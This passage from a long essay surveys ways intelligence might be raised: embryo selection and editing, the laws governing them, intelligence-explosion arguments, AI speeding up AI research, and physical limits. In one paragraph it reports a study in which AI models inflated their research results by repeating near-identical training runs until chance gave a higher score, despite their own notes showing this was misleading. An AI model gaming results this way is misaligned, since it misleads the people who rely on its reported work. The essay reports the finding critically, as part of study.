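| Wolfram and colleagues, corrected for test error | 0.45 | 5.5 | 7.3 | 14.6 |
| Nucleus, as given by Radar Digital | 0.44 | 5.4 | 7.2 | 14.3 |
| Upper limit in The Infinitesimal | 0.37 | 4.6 | 6.1 | 12.2 |
| Wolfram and colleagues, uncorrected | 0.36 | 4.4 | 5.8 | 11.6 |
| Adult twins in England and Wales, older public score | 0.15 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 4.9 |

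Most of the disagreement between Gusev and the companies is about test error. Gusev's limit is for results on a test, and correcting for that error, as Wolfram and colleagues do, would raise it to nearly eight points. The Herasight score would still have reached nine-tenths of that limit, so either it is close to the best that any such score can do, or the limit is too low. Recent whole-genome studies, which include rarer variants, attribute 33 to 40 per cent of the variation in cognitive ability to genetic variants. A score that captured 40 per cent of the variation, and lost no accuracy when comparing siblings, would raise the gain from choosing among ten embryos to about ten points.

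Each additional embryo adds less to the expected gain. On the Wolfram estimate, a hundred embryos would give a gain of 12 points and a thousand would give 15. Porneso says that selection suits people who can produce ten or more viable embryos, which many infertile couples cannot do. Embryos may also fail to implant. If each had a 50% chance of becoming a baby and the parents tried the highest-ranked first, the expected gain from ten embryos would fall from 7.3 points to 5.3. Komando (2026), in *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ*, attributes a similar estimate, about five points over an average embryo, to an outside analysis.

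The gain is smaller still for many families, because most of the data come from people of European ancestry. Wolfram and colleagues found that their score kept 66 per cent of its effect among African American children and 59 per cent among East Asian American children, though the East Asian American group had only 136 children. At 66 per cent, selecting the best of ten embryos would add 4.8 points.

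All these figures are averages, and an individual child could turn out very differently. Siblings' IQs typically vary by about 10.6 points around their family's average, and the score does not predict most of that variation. Under the Wolfram estimate, the highest-scoring of ten embryos would go on to have the highest IQ only about 27 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for an embryo picked at random.

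The effect on society would also be small at first. Komando reports that about 2 per cent of American babies are born through IVF. If all of them gained 7.3 points, the number of people in their generation with IQs above 160 would rise by about 12 per cent. If every American child gained as much, the number would be seven times as high as it would be without the gains.

### Could selection do harm?

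Selecting for intelligence might also select for something unwanted. Wolfram and colleagues checked 19 diseases and 20 psychological traits and found little sign of this. Children with higher scores had fewer symptoms of attention disorders and psychosis, and no more signs of autism. But the psychological results compared children from different families, so advantages at home could hide a harmful effect of the variants. The children were nine or ten, too young for most cases of schizophrenia or bipolar disorder to have appeared.

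Gusev notes that in UK Biobank, variants that seem to raise intelligence in their carriers tend to go with lower intelligence in the carriers' children, after accounting for which variants the children inherited. The correlation was −0.59, and researchers could not fully explain it by the kind of people who volunteer for the study. Gusev doubts that the same genes really have opposite effects in parents and children. He thinks an unknown distortion in the data is more likely. If so, it may also affect the scores that companies build from the data.

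Professional bodies oppose the practice for now. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine said that the evidence does not support the accuracy, safety or clinical value of polygenic screening, and that clinics should not offer it. It also holds that choosing embryos for traits such as intelligence is outside reproductive medicine. Porneso notes that the International Society of Psychiatric Genetics regards polygenic scores as a research tool and does not recommend them for clinical use.

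The first objection, about accuracy, would weaken if the scores kept predicting well in tests on siblings. But the companies' predictions are still based on data from adults and on models, and nobody has followed selected children long enough to compare their intelligence with the forecast. Greater accuracy would not affect the objection about the purpose of medicine or worries about a child's freedom to become someone its parents did not plan.

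In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's self-regulator, criticised Nucleus's marketing. The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) reports that the division found Nucleus had overstated how accurately it could predict IQ, height, eye colour and disease risk. In particular, Nucleus had not shown that it could accurately identify the embryo that would have the highest adult IQ. The 27 per cent figure supports that criticism, even if the company's figures for average gains are right. Nucleus disagreed with the division and said it would appeal.

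### The distance to the best possible genome

Selecting among ten embryos can make high ability more common, but it is a poor way to exceed the human maximum, because the couple could have had the same child by chance. The much larger claims about genetics are based on a hypothetical person who has all the favourable variants at once.

Suppose that *N* places in the genome affect intelligence, that each has a favourable and an unfavourable variant, and that both are equally common. Everyone has two copies of each place, so inheriting a genome is like tossing 2*N* coins and counting the heads. The average is *N* heads, with a standard deviation of √(*N*/2). The best possible genome has 2*N* heads, which is *N* more than average. In standard deviations, it lies above the mean by

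*N* / √(*N*/2) = √(2*N*)

If *N* is 10,000, this comes to about 141 standard deviations. In 20,000 coin tosses, almost everyone gets between 9,700 and 10,300 heads. Nobody has ever come close to 20,000, although each of the genetic variants that the heads represent is common in the population.

If additive genetic effects explain half the variance in IQ, one genetic standard deviation is worth 10.6 points, and extrapolating to the best possible genome gives about 1,500 extra points. An IQ that high has no meaning, and the figure is not a forecast of enormous ability either.

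The same calculation for height shows why. Thousands of variants affect height too, and with 10,000 equal ones the best genome would make a man almost nine metres taller than average. His bones would break long before he reached that height. The calculation assumes that each variant adds the same amount regardless of the others, and researchers have tested this only among people alive today, nearly all of whom lie within five standard deviations of the mean. In the English and Welsh twins, the effect of the score on ability was as strong at the extremes as in the middle. That supports the assumption for the next few points, but it is not evidence about a genome 50 or 100 standard deviations from the mean.

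The result also depends on how common the favourable variants already are. If each has a frequency *p*, the distance to the best genome becomes

√(2*N*(1 − *p*)/*p*)

The distance falls from 141 to 47 standard deviations when *p* is 0.9, and to 14 when *p* is 0.99. If much of the variation in intelligence comes from rare, slightly harmful mutations, most people already have the better variant at most of the places where those mutations occur. Removing every such mutation would then produce a very healthy brain of the familiar kind, though it might still be well beyond any that has existed.

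Farm breeding suggests that selection can push a trait well beyond its natural range. In 2014 Martin Zuidhof and colleagues raised a chicken strain unchanged since 1957 alongside a 2005 meat strain, on the same feed. At eight weeks the modern birds weighed more than four times as much. Breeders had achieved this mainly by combining genetic variants that chickens already had. But fast-growing chickens are prone to lameness and heart failure, because the variants that add weight also affect the rest of the body. Large genetic changes to raise intelligence could likewise have serious side effects, as Algernon's law suggests.

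Breeders also had an advantage that designers of human genomes would lack. Each generation of chickens had to grow up and reproduce, so the breeders saw what had gone wrong and did not breed the worst birds.

### Repeated selection in the laboratory

In 2014 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom described a way to compress many generations of breeding into a few years. Laboratory workers would score embryos, take stem cells from the best ones and turn those cells into eggs and sperm. They would combine these to make new embryos and repeat the process. No child would be born until the end. Shulman and Bostrom thought each round might take six months or less.

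They assumed that predicted IQs among a couple's embryos would have a standard deviation of 7.5 points, which is what a perfect genetic score would give if additive genetic effects explained half the variation in IQ. Choosing the best of ten embryos would then gain 11.5 points in one round. They estimated that five rounds would gain less than 65 points and ten rounds less than 130, because each round reduces the variation that selection needs.

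The best current estimate for the standard deviation is 4.8 points rather than 7.5. With that figure, five rounds of selection would in theory add up to 37 points if each round worked as well as the first, raising an average child's expected IQ to about 137. Selection that started with the embryos of very able parents might produce people more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived.

Later rounds would probably work less well than the first, though. Most variants in a polygenic score are only markers near the unknown variants that affect intelligence. A child usually inherits a marker and its neighbour together, so the score can be used to choose between siblings even if nobody knows which variants have the effect. Over several generations, the reshuffling of DNA separates some of these pairs, and the score becomes less accurate. Researchers could correct this by measuring the intelligence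 of people from each generation and recalculating the weights, but the method is designed so that the intermediate generations never grow into people.

Family relationships would also change. If each round combines embryos from unrelated lines, a child born after five rounds would descend from 32 living adults and inherit about 3 per cent of its DNA from each. A couple who wanted to use only their own DNA would have to cross their embryos with each other, which is genetically the same as incest between siblings and carries the same risk of inherited disease.

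The method also depends on making eggs and sperm from stem cells. In 2016 Japanese researchers grew mouse eggs in a dish from stem cells and bred healthy pups from them. Human eggs have proved much harder to make. Stem cells pick up mutations and faulty chemical marks on their DNA as they multiply in the laboratory, and every round could add more. An embryo a few days old would show no sign of an error that slightly impaired the brain.

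### Editing embryos

Editing could in principle skip the generations of selection and write the favourable variants into one embryo. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. His aim was to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court later sent him to prison. Cutting both strands of DNA is risky, because the cell can lose or rearrange long stretches while repairing the break.

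Base editing is gentler because it chemically converts one letter of DNA into another at a chosen place without cutting both strands. In 2017 a team in Guangzhou used it on cloned human embryos to correct a single-letter mutation that causes a blood disease. It worked in some of them, but some of the corrected embryos contained a mixture of edited and unedited cells. Researchers were still base editing human embryos in 2026. However, a single-letter fault is the easiest target, because doctors know exactly which letter is wrong and what the right one would do.

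Intelligence has no such target. In the model with 10,000 equal variants, each favourable copy adds only 0.15 IQ points, so a gain of 30 points would require about 200 changes. That is a small fraction of the 10,000 unfavourable copies an average person has. Real variants have unequal effects, so an editor who began with the largest would need fewer changes. But if each change had a 1 per cent chance of causing serious damage, an embryo would have only a 13 per cent chance of avoiding such damage after 200 changes. If the risk were 0.1 per cent per change, that chance would be 82 per cent.

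Even perfect editing tools would not raise intelligence unless researchers knew which DNA letters to change. Porneso notes that almost all the variants in these scores lie in stretches of DNA with no known function, and that tracing cause and effect is difficult even with the best molecular methods. Selection among siblings can use a marker, a variant that tends to be inherited with the one that has the effect, but editing the marker alone would do nothing. Learning which variants to edit may take longer than developing the tools.

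Companies that sell embryo selection expect it to come before editing. In SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight says that editing many places in the genome at once "may be quite a few years away". Anomaly has a commercial interest in that view, but the technical obstacles to editing support it.

### What the law allows

No US federal law forbids parents from choosing an embryo for its predicted intelligence, and the American Society for Reproductive Medicine's position on the practice does not bind clinics. Nucleus Genomics charges about $6,000, on top of the cost of IVF, to rank up to 20 embryos from data that the parents supply. TBPN Digest's *Nucleus Genomics launches embryo IQ and disease screening* (2025), a summary of an interview with the company's founder, reports that the company avoids regulation as a medical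 device by not recommending which embryo to implant and by presenting its trait predictions as something other than medical diagnosis.

American rules on editing are much stricter in practice. Since late 2015, Congress has included a clause in the Food and Drug Administration's budget that stops the agency from considering any trial in which an edited embryo would be used to start a pregnancy. Such a trial needs the agency's permission, so the clause works as a ban for as long as Congress keeps renewing it. Another budget clause denies federal money to research that creates or destroys human embryos, but private laboratories in many states can still edit embryos for research.

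Under Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, amended in 2008, clinics may test embryos only for listed purposes, chiefly to avoid serious illness or disability, and selecting for intelligence is not one of them. The Act also allows clinics to implant only embryos that have unaltered DNA and were made from eggs and sperm that came from a person's ovaries or testes. This rules out edited babies and the last step of repeated selection. Scientists with a licence may edit embryos for research, but must stop within 14 days of fertilisation.

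The British ban on selection has a gap, because patients have a right to data about their embryos. In December 2025 the *Guardian* reported that some couples were getting the raw genetic data from their clinics and sending it to Herasight in the United States for ranking. A clinic is not allowed to choose an embryo based on that ranking, but it may be unable to tell why a couple prefers one healthy embryo to another.

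## Could intelligence go on growing without end?

If enhanced people found better ways to enhance people, each generation could surpass the last. The best-known version of this idea concerns machines. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) argued that such a machine would start an "intelligence explosion", because designing machines is an intellectual activity and each machine could design a better one. The same reasoning applies to any mind that can make a more capable one.

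David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned this into a formal argument, so that critics could dispute one premise at a time. In simplified form, the premises are:

1. Humans will create a mind at least as intelligent as their own.
2. They will do it by an extendible method, meaning one that they can soon improve to produce a mind more intelligent than any human.
3. A more intelligent mind can design minds that are better in at least the same proportion.

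If all three are true and nothing interrupts the process, it leads to a mind as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. War or a shortage of resources could interrupt it, but Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle is that humans or their successors will choose not to continue.

Ordinary reproduction creates human-level minds, but there is no obvious way to improve it so that it creates more intelligent ones. Chalmers allows that genetic engineering could change this. He also thinks enhanced brains could begin an intelligence explosion, since the people who have them might discover further enhancements. But he expects the slowness and structure of biological brains to limit them, so enhancement would be at most a first stage.

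The argument depends most on its third premise, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if each gain is only half the previous one, falling from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5, and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent, however many generations follow.

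Even if the ability to design minds does explode, other abilities might not. Chalmers points out that other capacities people care about, such as doing science, making peace and being happy, would grow with it only if they were linked to it. This matters for the special faculties in Bostrom's letter, because each generation of programmers could be better than the last without having a better sense of humour. Chalmers replies that the link could be indirect, since a brilliant designer with no ear for music might still be able to build a mind that had one.

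### Slowing, steady and runaway growth

A simple equation shows how much depends on the returns to intelligence:

d*I*/d*t* = *k* × *I*^*a*

Here *I* is intelligence, measured for instance by how much research a mind completes in a year, and *k* scales its growth rate. Cleverer minds contribute more to the next improvement, which raises the exponent *a*, but each improvement may be harder to find than the last, which lowers it. If useful effort grows as *I*^*b* and the effort needed for each further gain grows as *I*^*c*, then *a* = *b* − *c*. Every case in the table starts with intelligence growing at a rate of 10 per cent a year.

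| *a* | Time to double | Time to grow tenfold | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.3 years | 43 years | 612 years |
| 1 | 6.9 years | 23 years | 69 years |
| 1.5 | 5.9 years | 13.7 years | 19.4 years |

When *a* is below 1, growth continues forever, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. When *a* is exactly 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. When *a* is above 1, the doublings become so short that infinitely many fit into a finite time (20 years in the last row). Nothing physical can become infinite, so some limit must slow the growth before then.

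Chalmers quotes an early example of runaway growth from Yudkowsky. Suppose computers double in speed for every two years their designers spend working, and the designers are AI systems running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the next takes six months, and the infinite series of doublings is over in four years.

The value of *a* also depends on the scale. If a quantity grows exponentially, its logarithm grows at a constant rate, so *a* is 1 for the quantity and 0 for its logarithm. Chalmers concedes that his argument will succeed for some measures of intelligence and fail for others. IQ points are a poor choice because they measure rank in a population. The amount of research done in a year is better because it also drives the next step.

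### A slow loop and a fast one

Embryo selection would make a very slow loop. Choosing the best of ten embryos adds about 7 IQ points, and a human generation takes about 25 years. If every couple in every generation did this, and the gains kept adding up, average IQ would rise by 28 points in a century and by 105 points, or seven standard deviations, in 375 years.

This would become a feedback loop only if the cleverer generations improved the method, and there is a limit to how much they could. A perfect genetic score would raise the gain from about 7 points to 11.5. Choosing from a thousand embryos instead of ten would then raise it to about 24. The 25 years would hardly change, because even very clever children have to grow up before they can do research.

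Steady growth in IQ would still rapidly increase the number of exceptional people. If the average rose by 28 points and the spread stayed the same, about 500 times as many people would score above 160 on today's scale. Such a large group of researchers would probably do more than refine embryo selection. They might invent a different method, which would change the value of *k* in the equation.

The loop would be much faster with an emulated researcher running 1,000 times faster than a brain, who could do 25 years of thinking in nine days. If a team of such researchers needed ten years of their own time to double their speed, the first doubling would take less than four days. If every later doubling also took ten years of their time, the whole series would finish in just over a week.

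That calculation assumes that the team never has to wait for anything. A laboratory experiment that takes a day would seem to last 2.7 years to someone thinking 1,000 times faster. If a share *f* of a project speeds up by a factor *s* and the rest does not, the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

If a project is 90 per cent thinking and 10 per cent waiting for experiments, a researcher who thinks 1,000 times faster finishes it only 9.9 times faster. If it is 99 per cent thinking, she finishes 91 times faster. The fast loop would therefore work best in mathematics and software, where a computer can do most of the testing, and much less well in biology, where researchers have to wait for cells to grow.

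### How to emulate a brain

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, argues that people who want to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological minds will probably have to give up their biological brains. They might replace the brain part by part, or scan it and load the result into a computer. Whole brain emulation is the second method, and it has four steps:

1. Scan. Technicians preserve a brain with chemicals, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. This destroys the brain.
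2. Trace. Software follows each nerve fibre from slice to slice and finds the synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to each other. People correct its mistakes. The result is a wiring diagram, or connectome.
3. Model. Researchers write equations for how each neuron responds to its inputs, and estimate how strongly each synapse excites or inhibits the next neuron.
4. Run. A computer updates all the neurons in tiny steps of time. A simulated body supplies sensations and carries out movements.

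Researchers have come closest to doing all this with the fruit fly. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring diagram of an adult fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a model in which every neuron follows the same rule, adding up its inputs and firing when the total passes a threshold. When they switched on the simulated neurons that detect sugar, the activity spread to the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts, as it does in a real fly. Experiments on living flies confirmed many of the model's other predictions about feeding and grooming. But the model could not learn, and its neurons did not fire until someone stimulated them.

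Work on mice covers only part of the brain. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. The sample contains about 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. Before scanning it, the researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos. They also trained an AI model on such recordings to predict how neurons would respond to new videos. The model imitates the responses of part of the brain without copying the mechanism that produces them, so it is not an emulation.

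In 2024 a team from Harvard and Google published a scan of one cubic millimetre of human cortex that took up 1,400 terabytes. A whole mouse brain is about 500 times larger than that sample, and a human brain is more than a million times larger. At the same rate, a scan of a whole human brain would take up about 1.7 billion terabytes. Better microscopes and storage could eventually make such a scan practical.

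Knowing a brain's wiring is not enough to reproduce its behavior, though. Biologists mapped nearly all the connections among the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986, and decades later they still could not reproduce everything the worm does. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and found that the signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring. One reason is that neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells the neurons do not touch, and a wiring diagram does not show those signals.

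Learning may be the hardest brain function to copy. According to Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, scientists have some understanding of what happens inside a neuron in less than a second, but know little about processes that take more than five seconds. These slower processes include strengthening and weakening synapses and switching genes on and off. An emulation without them might resemble Henry Molaison, who lost the ability to form lasting new memories after brain surgery in 1953. He could hold a conversation but forgot it within minutes. An emulated scientist with the same problem could not build on yesterday's work, however fast the computer was. Guessing at the missing processes could also change what the emulated person cares about.

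If these problems were solved, computing power would probably not be the main obstacle. The middle estimate for a human brain is 10¹⁵ operations a second, so running one 1,000 times faster would take 10¹⁸. The largest scientific supercomputers of the mid-2020s could do that many, though they used 20 to 30 megawatts, over a million times as much power as a brain.

Chalmers doubts that emulation is an extendible method by itself, because a more accurate copy of a brain is not a more intelligent one. But a computer could run many copies of an emulation at once, and researchers could change one copy, compare it with the original and undo the change if it did harm. Nobody can do this with a living person. Emulation might therefore be most useful for finding out which changes make a brain think better.

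### Do ideas become too hard to find?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that machines could reach human intelligence. He disputes the claim that they would then improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they were hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people.

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The easy fish are caught first, and the rest are harder to catch. For example, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Smarter researchers make more discoveries, but the remaining ones still get harder to make.

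Chalmers gives thin evidence for the proportionality thesis. He suggests that Alan Turing was able to invent the computer, while an average person would invent nothing important, because of a fairly small difference in ability. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of the field, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer.

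Thorstad also warns against assuming that rapid growth will last. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues found that world population had followed a curve that would become infinite on 13 November 2026. In the equation above, *a* would have been about 2. The curve had fitted many centuries of estimates until people began to have fewer children. That date has now passed, and the world population is about 8.2 billion.

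In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gave an example of growth like von Foerster's, in which each gain in a machine's intelligence makes the next one easier. The machine doubles its intelligence in 7.5 months, and its intelligence would become infinite at 18 months. To justify this, Bostrom assumed that computers had been doubling in capacity every 18 months while the effort devoted to improving them stayed roughly constant. Thorstad objects that the effort had not stayed constant. The research needed to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

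Thorstad is right that this rules out Bostrom's assumption, but the same figures do not rule out runaway growth. An eighteenfold rise in effort is about four doublings. In the same 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of the transistor count, even though ideas were getting harder to find.

Economists use this ratio to judge whether a feedback loop would speed up or slow down. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, defines it for AI as

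*r* = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

In a common model, efficiency *A* grows with research effort *R* according to

d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *R*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

where *λ* measures how much extra effort helps and *β* measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. When both quantities grow at steady rates, *r* equals *λ*/*β*. If AI then takes over the research, so that effort rises in proportion to *A*, the equation becomes the one in the table, with *a* = 1 + *λ* − *β*. Growth runs away if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. So the fact that ideas get harder to find does not settle the matter. What counts is whether they get harder faster than the researchers get better.

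Thorstad's best answer is that a chip with twice as many transistors is not twice as good at research. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power had produced only steady improvements in chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein structure prediction. For chess and Go, much of this pattern comes from the Elo rating scale. A 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one, and an 800-point lead means a hundred to one, so a steady rise in rating multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent. The weather example is stronger, because a forecast that reaches one day further ahead really is only one day better.

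Thorstad's objections make a sudden leap to godlike intelligence look unlikely without much better evidence. They do little to weaken the case for slower growth, which would still be enough to take minds beyond human genius. He accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only slightly beyond what is known. Even with *a* at 0.5, where each doubling takes longer than the last, the table shows a tenfold gain in 43 years.

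### When AI helps to build AI

AI research is the only loop of this kind that has already started. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude writes a significant share of the company's code, but that a gap remains between today's AI and a system that could design its own successor.

The research group Epoch AI tested that gap directly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours on specialised chips to invent a better way to train language models. The researchers compared the results with a method that humans had recently published and the models had never seen. Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's improvement on a generous count, and 15 per cent after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Sol seemed to have copied older techniques. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

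Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score, although their own notes indicated that this was misleading. Newer models that had probably been trained on the human paper did better but still could not fully match it, so the models had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating its own development, though they describe recent progress as exceptionally fast. Results from one task can't show how long the gap will last.

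AI can speed up research long before it can do all of it. O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, reports that METR evaluated Anthropic and found that its models' overall capabilities were improving twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier. Staff had informally claimed that AI made researchers twelve times as productive. METR's public report left out most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative, so outsiders cannot properly check the conclusion.

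Experiments also use computing power, and this explains part of why individual gains shrink on the way to overall progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

With computing held fixed, doubling the rate of progress would require 3.5 times as much labour. By this formula, a real twelvefold rise in researchers' productivity would have made progress almost four times as fast, so either the staff were too optimistic or the formula overstates the effect of labour. METR credited AI with 80 per cent of Anthropic's acceleration. Tadepalli argues that AI's share falls below half after counting the extra computing power a company would buy for its faster researchers. *My picture of the present in AI* also estimates that engineers elsewhere work 1.6 times as fast but that overall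 progress is only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast.

The most striking sign of acceleration comes from figures OpenAI published in November 2026 on how well 13 of its models, before the later stages of training, could predict the contents of the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the models' error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. A sudden change of pace is not necessarily caused by feedback, because a single discovery could raise *k* once, and growth would then continue steadily at the new rate. Runaway growth would appear as repeated increases in pace.

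The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist made a similar point about Anthropic in November 2026, in the LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. On a public index of AI capabilities, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began to train models to reason at length. Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once and then improved at a fairly constant rate, so Anthropic's speedup may have come from adopting the same kind of training later. If AI's help were the main cause of the speedup, the pace should keep rising over the next few years.

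Whether progress comes mainly from better methods or from more computing power matters for the loop, because AI can discover a new method much sooner than anyone can build a chip factory. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, often far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). These statements make a loop driven by software alone more plausible. But Kaplan also regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since researchers need it to test which ideas work.

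Davidson examines another reason why past progress may lead us to overestimate what software could do alone. Some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In Davidson's invented example, a technique might make training 1.1 times as efficient when someone discovers it and four times as efficient after the company has built much larger computers. In a loop with a fixed stock of chips, only the first gain would be available. Davidson guesses that companies measure their progress often enough to keep this error small, and asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

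So AI has begun to speed up AI research, but nobody has shown that *a* is above 1. Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI think the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and recommend experiments. For example, a company could give similar teams different amounts of computing power or AI assistance and compare what they discover.

We can infer little about enhanced humans from these results. Better researchers would also help the feedback loop in human enhancement, but progress would have to wait until children grew up or someone solved the problems of emulation.

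### Energy, distance and heat

Whatever the value of *a*, physics limits what a mind can do with a given amount of energy. In 1961 Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information at temperature *T* must release at least

*E* = *k*<sub>B</sub> × *T* × ln 2

of energy as heat, where *k*<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain that uses 20 watts for 10¹⁵ operations a second spends 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules on each, about seven million times as much. Each operation may have to erase many bits, but if it erased a thousand, the brain would still use 7,000 times the minimum. Nvidia's H100, a chip that many AI companies used in the mid-2020s, needs about 35 times as much energy per operation as this estimate for the brain. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can in principle avoid most erasures by making its steps reversible, so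 even Landauer's figure may not be the final limit.

Signal delay limits how large a mind can be and still act as one. Light takes 3.3 milliseconds to cross 1,000 kilometres, while a nerve signal can take more than ten milliseconds to cross a human brain. A mind as wide as a large country could therefore be as unified as ours if it thought no faster than we do.

Such a mind would have trouble if it also thought quickly. At 1,000 times human speed, a signal delay of 3.3 milliseconds would seem like 3.3 seconds, and one side would always be waiting for the other. Suppose a unified mind needs signals to cross it within what feels to it like ten milliseconds. Even with signals travelling at the speed of light, it could be at most 3,000 kilometres wide if it thought at human speed, 3 kilometres at 1,000 times that speed and 3 metres at a million times. A larger system could contain many fast minds,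 but they would have to work together as separate people do.

Making a mind smaller makes it harder to cool. If engineers halve a computer's height, width and depth without removing anything from it, the same heat has to escape through a quarter of the surface. A very fast mind would have to be small to avoid delays, so it would also have to be very efficient to avoid overheating.

Some problems would remain out of reach even for a mind near these limits. A puzzle with *n* on-off switches has 2^*n* combinations. If the only way to solve it is to try them all, a mind a million times faster can handle only about 20 more switches in the same time. Better methods would help with many puzzles, as they have in mathematics, but probably not with all of them.

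### What "open-ended" can mean

Intelligence probably cannot grow without end. In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed that a civilisation could have infinitely many thoughts with a finite supply of energy, by thinking ever more slowly as the universe cooled. But in 1998 astronomers discovered that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. This puts most of the universe's energy permanently out of reach and probably prevents it from cooling below a certain temperature, so Dyson's plan no longer seems to work. A mind with finite energy and space also has only a finite number of possible states, so it would eventually have to forget some things to learn others.

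But the limit is extremely far away. Sunlight reaches the Earth at a rate of about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, enough to power a million human brains for every person now alive. The Sun's total output is about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. If each operation erased one bit at Landauer's minimum energy, that power would support about 10³² times as many operations as a single human brain performs.

A process that doubled every two years would use up even this much room in a little over two centuries, because a factor of 10³² is only about 107 doublings. The genetic loop, by contrast, would take nearly four centuries to raise IQ by seven standard deviations. So whether growth seems open-ended to the people living through it depends on its speed as well as the distance to the limit.

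There is also no limit to what a mind could study. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent set of axioms that covers basic arithmetic, and whose proofs a machine could check, can prove every truth of arithmetic. Mathematicians could add new axioms forever and still have open questions. A mind that had stopped growing could keep making discoveries if it forgot some earlier ones to make room.

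## What is greater insight good for?

If extra intelligence stopped helping at some level within the human range, minds far beyond that range would have little practical value. Many psychologists have believed the threshold hypothesis, which holds that intelligence matters up to an IQ of about 120 and that beyond that success depends on creativity, character and luck. The hypothesis is easy to believe because most people have met someone brilliant who achieved little. Testing it takes large numbers of exceptionally able people and several decades.

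### What ability buys at the top of the human range

The psychologist Julian Stanley founded the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth in 1971. Ordinary school tests cannot separate very able children, because they all score near the maximum. Stanley therefore gave 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, an exam for older teenagers applying to American colleges. Few of the children had studied algebra, so they had to work out much of the mathematics for themselves. Lubinski and Benbow (2006), in *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years*, compared what three groups had achieved by the age of 33:

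| Ability at 12 or 13 | Recruited | People | Share with a doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 1972–74 | 2,188 | about 25% |
| Top 1 in 200 | 1976–79 | 778 | just over 30% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 1980–83 | 501 | just over 50% |

Only about 1 per cent of Americans earn a doctorate, even counting degrees in law and medicine. But the groups grew up in different years and places, and the last figure covers only those who qualified in mathematics. Lubinski and Benbow (2021), in *Intellectual Precocity*, give lower figures from later follow-ups of 44 per cent for 320 of the ablest participants and 37 per cent for a similar sample from Duke University.

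Comparing people within the same group is fairer. In 2005 Jonathan Wai, Lubinski and Benbow compared the top quarter in mathematics within the first two groups, who had averaged 620 on the SAT, with the bottom quarter, who had averaged 455. Two decades after the test, the top quarter had more doctorates, more patents and more tenured posts at leading universities. The bottom quarter were also in the top 1 per cent of ability, so it cannot be right that extra ability stops mattering for these achievements above an IQ of 120.

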